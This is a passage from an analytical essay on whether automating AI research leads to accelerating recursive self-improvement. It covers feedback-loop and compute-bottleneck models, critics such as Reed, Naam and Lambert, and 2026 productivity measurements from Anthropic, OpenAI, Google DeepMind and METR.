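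We multiply the elasticities *e*₂ and *e*₃ because they are successive links in one loop. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the rate of improvement, then 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.6 per cent to that rate. If either elasticity is zero, the loop contributes nothing. A company could have highly capable AI and no acceleration because the AI's help made no difference to the research, or because better algorithms no longer made the AI more capable.

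Jones's model is a special case. There, *e*₁ is 1 − *β*, *e*₂ is *λ*, and *e*₃ is 1 because doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce. The sum is 1 + *λ* − *β*, so the condition is the same as *r* > 1.

The effects of separate feedback loops add together, so several loops that are too weak to cause acceleration alone might do so together. More capable AI can also earn money that pays for more chips and data, for instance. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition for acceleration in a whole economy where progress in one sector helps research in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

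That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists put the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13 per cent of tasks automated. They say the figure is low because they rule out bottlenecks in tasks that only humans can do. They believe such bottlenecks matter, but argue that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset them. Ord cites their paper as an example of the usual continuous approach, so his point about generation times applies to it too. Even if the simulation is right that growth would become very fast, it could be wrong that growth would head towards infinity.

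### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI research now meets the condition, using Epoch AI's index to measure capability. They concluded that progress in AI would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

The calculation starts from a comparison of models of different sizes, which suggests that gaining a point takes about 15 per cent more training computation (1 divided by 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, so gaining a point also takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.

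They then estimate how much harder research gets as efficiency rises. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research, such as staff and chips, have both roughly tripled each year. Keeping a steady pace has therefore taken about 1 per cent more research effort for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Once a model has gained a point, keeping that pace takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If the better model supplies more than that, progress speeds up.

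Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

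$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback was getting stronger.

### How firm the estimate is

The 9 per cent is an average, so the most recent gain could be higher. If the gain had grown steadily from 2 per cent for the first point to 16 per cent for the last, it would also average 9 per cent, but the latest gain would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

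Other errors probably make the 9 per cent estimate too high. Engineers often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point was only about 4 per cent. Research as a whole also speeds up less than engineers' work does, because it needs computing power for experiments too.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range widely, depending partly on whether they cover the whole process of building a model or only the early stage of training. The growth of research inputs is also unclear. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding assistants had risen a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that total inputs may now be growing faster than before. Changing these two growth rates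 moves the threshold a long way:

| Efficiency each year | Research inputs each year | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

The first row gives the values Cunningham and colleagues used. The tenfold and 2.5-fold figures come from other estimates they cite, and the fivefold growth in inputs is only an illustration. With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough.

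The gain per point can also be estimated without relying on what engineers report. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that an extra point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. How much this helps depends on how much of the research relies on AI workers. Under the simplifying assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues make, this can be estimated from the share of a company's research budget that goes on running them, a figure no company has published. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to exceed about half if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, and would have to be nearly the whole budget if a point is worth only 15 per cent more.

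In a note for METR, two of the researchers described their calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how much gains in capability speed up algorithmic progress, and they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate is mainly useful for showing what to measure. It is only weak evidence that progress was below the threshold in 2026, and even weaker evidence that progress will stay below it, because the gain per point can rise as models improve.

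### A tipping point in the research system

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by treating improvements like infections. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if each infects fewer. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for AI research,

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

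Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, approval and training, and *σ* is how much harder research becomes as capability advances. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

Suppose a gain in ability could make later research 10 per cent more productive, while the remaining problems become 4 per cent harder. If half of the benefit reaches the next system, *R* is 5/4, or 1.25, and the gain amplifies itself. If overloaded reviewers let only 30 per cent through, *R* is 3/4 and the gain fades. The AI system is the same in both cases, so the tipping point depends on the whole research system, including its people, procedures and computers, and doesn't correspond to any particular level of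 intelligence.

A group of companies can sustain amplification even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose each unit of gain at one of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of further gain there and 0.4 units at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory can sustain amplification alone, because 0.7 is below the tipping point of 1. But if both make a gain of one unit, each then gains 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from its competitor's, for a total of 1.1, so the gains grow in the next cycle.

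Money affects the speed of research more than it affects *R*. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers and computing power make capability grow faster without changing whether gains amplify. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether self-amplification is happening. The delay before an improvement feeds back also limits how fast amplification can go. With *R* at 1.25 and a delay of six months, a small lead takes at least 19 months to double, however much a company spends. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the delay or raise *R*.

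Burtsev illustrates the effect of stronger feedback with a simulation in which research becomes harder as capability approaches the limit of current methods. The simulation marks AGI halfway to that limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way. Both marks are arbitrary, and the 24 years to AGI without feedback come from surveys of experts, so the differences between the rows matter more than the dates:

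| Strength of feedback, *a* | Highest value of *R* | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback speeds up progress even when *R* never gets near 1. At *a* = 0.5, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. When *R* does pass 1, amplification is very slow at first. At *a* = 3, *R* rises just above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, as research gets harder, so an observer might never notice the change. But the strongest feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. A scientific breakthrough that raised the limit could also start a new period of amplification after an earlier one had ended.

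### Gradual gains in ability and sharp changes in pace

In all these models, the feedback can strengthen by degrees while its long-run effects change completely. Jones's equation shows this if AI takes over research gradually. Suppose the number of human researchers stays fixed and AI does a share *s* of the research work, so that 1 per cent more AI labour raises the effective workforce by *s* per cent. Then *r* becomes 1 + *sλ* − *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.3, and a first doubling of 12 months in every case, the results are:

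| Share of research AI does | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 | 23% longer | 78 months |
| 25% | 0.85 | 11% longer | 31 months |
| 50% | 1 | the same | 12 months |
| 75% | 1.15 | 10% shorter | 4.7 months |
| 100% | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 1.8 months |

No row requires a kind of reasoning that the row above lacks. An AI system that could do 25 per cent of the work might get to 75 per cent by making fewer mistakes, judging ideas slightly better and keeping track of longer experiments, and progress would then speed up instead of slowing down.

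A system could also acquire every ability that research needs without setting off an explosion. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, with *β* = 0.7, then *r* is only 0.9 even when AI does all the research, and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Automation might still speed up research greatly at first, since AI researchers could be far more numerous and work much faster than the people they replaced, but progress would then slow.

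## Limits set by computing power, data and narrow skill

AI research needs experiments as well as thinking. Researchers can't be sure a new training method is better until they train a model with it, and that takes computing power. A company might be able to run millions of AI systems as researchers and still have enough chips for only a few large experiments a week. Whether this slows progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

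### How far thinking can replace experiments

Researchers with more time to think can drop bad ideas before testing them, try the rest on small models first, and design each experiment to answer several questions. But eventually they may have nothing to do except wait for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose staff become 1 per cent more expensive compared with computing power. If companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per employee, *σ* is 2. The easier it is to replace one input with the other, the higher *σ* is. If thinking *L* and experiments *K* have equal weight, the usual formula for research output *F* is

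$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

At *σ* = 1, where this formula breaks down, output is the square root of *K* times *L*. If both inputs start at 1 and only thinking increases, output grows as follows:

| *σ* | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
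| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

Output has a ceiling whenever *σ* is below 1, but the ceiling can be very high. When *σ* is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking only doubles output, and further thinking adds almost nothing. When *σ* is 0.9, output could grow 512-fold. A ceiling would rule out singular growth driven by extra thinking alone, but a high one would still allow an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

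*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for self-improvement when the supply of chips is fixed. In the earlier example, AI does all the research and the feedback strength *r* is 1.3. If *σ* is above 1, *r* stays at 1.3 in the long run and progress accelerates. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* falls to 1 and growth is steady. If *σ* is below 1, *r* eventually falls to 0.7, as if the number of researchers had stopped growing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff would speed up. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

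### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu then estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which suggests that thinking can easily replace computing power.

But a researcher may need experiments on AI models nearly as large as the leading ones, and those models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

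The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to staff, the leading models become 100 times larger, and a company uses 100 times more computing power per researcher. If we measure raw computing power, the company responded strongly to the lower price, and *σ* is 2. If we count experiments instead, each one now costs 10 times more relative to staff, but the company still runs the same number per researcher. *σ* is then 0, because the company hasn't replaced any experiments with thinking.

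The gap between the two estimates remained when Whitfill and Wu varied the data and methods:

| Data or method | *σ* for raw computing power | *σ* for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

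They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, so under that calculation even the more favourable approach implies a ceiling.

There are good reasons to distrust both columns. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. For the second column, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared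 with the assumed one to three, though the two ratios may not count the same things.

The data also come from a period when computing power per employee rose enormously. Automated research might instead make thinking plentiful while computing power stays scarce. The formula assumes *σ* is the same in both situations, which nobody has tested.

Whitfill and Wu helped write Cunningham's 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The paper proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Some models leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI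 thinking replaces human thinking, but acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress.

### Algorithms that pay off only in large models

A shortage of computing power could also limit the training of the final model. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising *A* above 100 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

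Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models simply because they expected to train ever larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size, and AI systems could join the search. The historical pattern of finding algorithms that suit large models might therefore change just when it started to matter.

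### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may eventually do all AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce systems that are good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI systems confined to a data centre could keep raising their test scores without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to represent.

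The argument starts from the claim that getting good at most things takes practice. Language models can practise programming because programmers' code is a huge record of their actual work. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

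Developers fill such gaps by building artificial environments in which a model can practise and receive a score. According to Reed, the company Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills do not transfer easily between tasks.

Automated researchers could build practice settings much faster, but they would have to know what counts as success. Reed notes that even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on a well-known test. In business or politics, the information needed to judge success may not exist yet. Researchers can't use a simulation to find out whether customers will like a new product if their preferences only become clear when they can buy it. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their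 systems throughout the economy to get the data they need, which will be slow and expensive.

### Learning from little data

The best reply is that a better learner needs less practice. Researchers call the amount a system learns from each example its sample efficiency. People routinely learn new jobs by reading about the work, using what they learned elsewhere, and improving after a few mistakes. AI researchers might find a way for models to do the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to improve test scores could discover methods for learning quickly while in use, which would soon turn a narrow skill into a broad one.

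Reed answers that even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency achieves nothing if there are no relevant data. That is true, but a complete lack of relevant data must be rare. A good learner can learn something from written advice and apply what it knows about people, money or machines to a new job. How much carries over is uncertain, and Reed is right that the record so far is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite opposing views on whether the main advances in AI came from better data or from algorithms that use data better.

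Reed also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without testing on a varied set of real problems. But they could keep whole families of computer-scored tasks out of training and see how fast a system learns them. ARC-AGI-3 works much like this, and AI systems' scores on it rose from very low to high in the four months after Reed's essay appeared in May 2026. That is good evidence that models can get much better at learning new tasks without first working in every part of the economy.

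Games give immediate feedback on every move, though, while a drug trial or a business strategy can take years to produce results. A fast learner would need fewer results but would still have to wait for each one. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for fields with slow feedback. It implies a delay rather than a permanent limit, and Reed agrees that superintelligence is possible.

Reed cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as holding a similar view, but Patel has since become more optimistic about automated research. Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to lead to AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models have improved very quickly because they can check answers and practise thousands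 of times. The comparison is a good reason to expect rapid progress in AI research, but Reed's doubts concern the next step, from AI research to everything else. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. The feedback loop requires only narrow capability. A system could get better at designing AI, and use that skill to improve further, without learning to run a company or treat patients.

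Algorithmic progress can therefore accelerate while broad capability slows down. Suppose algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling in less and less time, but broad capability depends increasingly on data that better algorithms can't supply. At first, 1 per cent more efficiency adds 1 per cent to broad capability, and this effect halves with each doubling:

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Gain in broad capability from 1% more efficiency | Yearly growth in broad capability |
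|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1% | 100% |
| Second | 10 months | 0.5% | 52% |
| Third | 8 months | 0.25% | 30% |
| Fourth | 6 months | 0.125% | 19% |

In this example, someone at the AI company would see algorithms improving twice as fast as before, while a customer would see progress slowing. Broad capability would keep growing at a steady rate only if each doubling took half as long as the one before.

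The division is less clear in reality than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could cover many tasks with easily checked answers, including much of programming and mathematics, and could eventually spread to others. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Even the narrow loop could stall if AI is good at only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of building a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs the same as before. Some processes may also have little room for improvement. For instance, if the programs that run calculations on the chips already reach 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts,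 in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining work.

### Naam on diminishing returns

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI's self-improvement loop is much too weak for a runaway. He estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

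Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarizes the reasoning in Naam's essay, which Smith published on his blog. Naam thinks that diminishing returns should make each gain in AI capability speed up research less than the one before, and that faster progress will take exponentially more money and computing power. He also argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, and that there is no sign yet of progress speeding up.

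Naam illustrates the strength of the loop using the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated a 9 per cent gain in research productivity per index point and a threshold of 15 per cent, so the feedback would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. They got the 9 per cent by assuming that AI had made engineers four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, a 1.4-fold gain is about 2 per cent a point, so the feedback would need to be about 7 times stronger. A shortfall in Naam's range is therefore reasonable, but so is a much smaller one, depending on which self-reported productivity gains one believes.

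His claim that progress was not speeding up is also open to dispute. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, even though each unit of progress cost more than the last. This can happen if spending grows faster than the cost of each advance.

### Lambert on friction

Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) argues, less mathematically, that three kinds of friction would stop the gains from compounding.

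Lambert first argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with lower error isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers balance many goals and get many ideas to work together. When Lambert was a doctoral student, people expected automated methods to take over the design of neural networks, but those methods never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than those methods did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

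He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that split up their work. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest can't, the job gets faster by a factor of

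$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}.$$

If 95 per cent of the work can be divided, ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, and a thousand workers 19.6 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make it more than 20 times as fast. These figures follow from the earlier formula for research output, with *σ* = 0.5 and different weights, so how much the ceiling matters depends on the share of the work that can't be divided. Better AI could reduce that share, for example by choosing the tasks itself. Lambert thinks AI systems would soon run into the same difficulty as human managers, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

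People will still decide who gets expensive computing power, and they will disagree about it. Lambert considers this a minor obstacle to progress, but doubts that any company would leave control of billions of dollars' worth of chips entirely to AI systems.

These frictions are plausible, but Lambert doesn't measure them, so we can't conclude from them that the feedback will stay below the level needed for acceleration. He still expected rapid progress in 2026, and accepted that AI might become able to replace most remote workers without a fast takeoff.

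### The choice of axes

Whether Lambert is right that progress will look more linear than exponential depends partly on what is plotted, as with chess ratings. Suppose the best model gains 10 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and each point takes about 15 per cent more training computation. Progress is then a straight line when plotted in points, but exponential, growing about fourfold a year, when plotted as the computation an unchanged method would need to reach the same score. The same progress may also look like diminishing returns when plotted as the computation needed for each point, because each one takes more than the last. METR's time horizons were still doubling every few months in November 2026, so Lambert's forecast looks wrong on that scale, but it could be right on another.

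Lambert warns that the beginning of an S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. A quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. One that starts out growing at almost the same rate but levels off at 1,000 times its initial value grows 31-fold, a difference too small for any current measure of AI to detect. After ten years, they have grown 1,024-fold and 506-fold. Early data therefore can't show whether growth will continue or is about to level off.

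A more direct test would be to time the same staff, using the same chips, on a fixed research task, once with an old model and once with a new one. The difference would be measured in days, so the test would not require a scale for intelligence.

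## Evidence from AI research inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their own models to do AI research, and in 2026 each published figures on how much the models contribute. Most of these figures measure the work AI does, such as the code it writes or the tasks it finishes. Code and finished tasks are easy to count, but AI can do a great deal of the work without speeding up progress much.

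### Code written by AI

Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, Infobae reported that October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In June, Anthropic had put the share at over 80 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also said in the filing that the amount of code each engineer contributed per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

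A team can leave nearly all of its coding to AI and still work only slightly faster. As with Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't take over sets the limit. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work on a project free, and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before, the project goes ten times faster. If the remaining work doubles, because people have much more code to check, the project goes only five times faster. In general,

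$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)\,g},$$

where *p* is the share of the work that becomes free and *g* is how many times larger the rest becomes.

Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 40 per cent of the time and AI eliminates nine tenths of that, 64 per cent of the work remains and the job goes about 1.6 times as fast. If the extra code also makes the remaining work a quarter larger, the job goes only 1.25 times as fast.

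AI can even write most of the code without saving anyone time. An engineer who writes 100 lines a day, and has an AI add another 900, works as long as before, though AI writes 90 per cent of the total. The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic has grown 45-fold, so most of it must be additional in this sense. Some of the additional code may be very useful, such as tests and tools that nobody had time to write before, but a line count doesn't measure usefulness. When the growth was only eightfold, Anthropic warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

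Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The improvement is striking, and the test measures results rather than how much code a model writes. But it covers only one well-defined task, and the code Anthropic uses to train its leading models presumably has much less room for improvement than the test code.

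### Research led by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was meant to cover all of this work, not only coding. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented it as one of several figures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

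The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. No task reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least collaborating in more than 90 per cent of the work.

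Claude models both investigated and rated the tasks, so a mistaken idea of what counts as leading could affect every rating. The figure also doesn't show how much time Claude saved. A task that Claude leads might take the supervisor ten minutes, or longer than doing the task by hand.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent doesn't mean Claude became 26 times better at research, because many tasks of similar difficulty can start to count at about the same time, as with the test scores discussed earlier. Suppose the difficulty of the tasks follows a bell curve and Claude's ability rises in equal steps. If the first step raises the share from 1 to 26 per cent, the second raises it to about 85 per cent and the third to more than 99.

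Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who calculated that on the current trend Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) This could well happen, but the projection assumes that the remaining tasks aren't much harder than the trend implies. In the shadow evaluations, agents did badly at deciding what to study and when to give up. If those decisions make up the last tenth of the work, the trend could level off below full automation.

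### Tasks finished at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

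A rough calculation shows what such success rates might be worth. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task after all. The average savings are then:

| Work | Agent's success rate | Average time saved on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, March | 23% | 11 minutes |
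| All tasks, October | 46% | 53 minutes |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 15 minutes |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 112 minutes |

The success rate doubled between March and October, but in this example the time saved grew almost fivefold, because the half-hour spent explaining and checking offset most of the benefit at first. Steadily improving agents can therefore make hardly any difference to research for a while and then quickly start to matter. The real savings could be larger, since a failed attempt may still be useful and researchers can do other things while an agent works.

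The change in the success rate may also partly reflect the choice of tasks. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will stop giving them tasks they are bound to fail, which raises the rate even if the agents stay the same. Or they may give agents harder tasks, which hides some of the improvement.

In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with agents finishing only 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours. An intern can get help along the way, whereas the 46 per cent covers only tasks that agents finished by themselves, and a system that can do some long tasks may still fail at many shorter ones.

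*Research acceleration* (2026), the September announcement, described researchers running several agents at once, writing code faster and doing more experiments. OpenAI thought agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

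OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a human worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure, which is especially easy to misread, counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method.

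### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind examined its own rate of progress and found no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind put down to more computing power and a larger investment by the organisation.

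In an interview published a month later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, describing it as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International calls him the lab's chief.

The two accounts may not conflict. If research is getting harder, AI could be contributing a lot to the gains while only keeping their pace steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work, or using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, as many people do. He gave an impression rather than a new measurement, so the October finding is better evidence about DeepMind's speed, at least up to October.

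### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models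 themselves.

The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| The same, 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
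| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, so in one year it made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate. A speedup of 1.1 times would have added only about five weeks' worth of progress, which hardly anyone would have noticed.

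METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic uses internally. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before.

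All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they reflect wider usefulness. AI systems also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further improvement hard to measure. News reports left out some of these caveats. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which readers could easily take to apply to everything the systems do.

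### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without the additional help from AI. METR considers this share very uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

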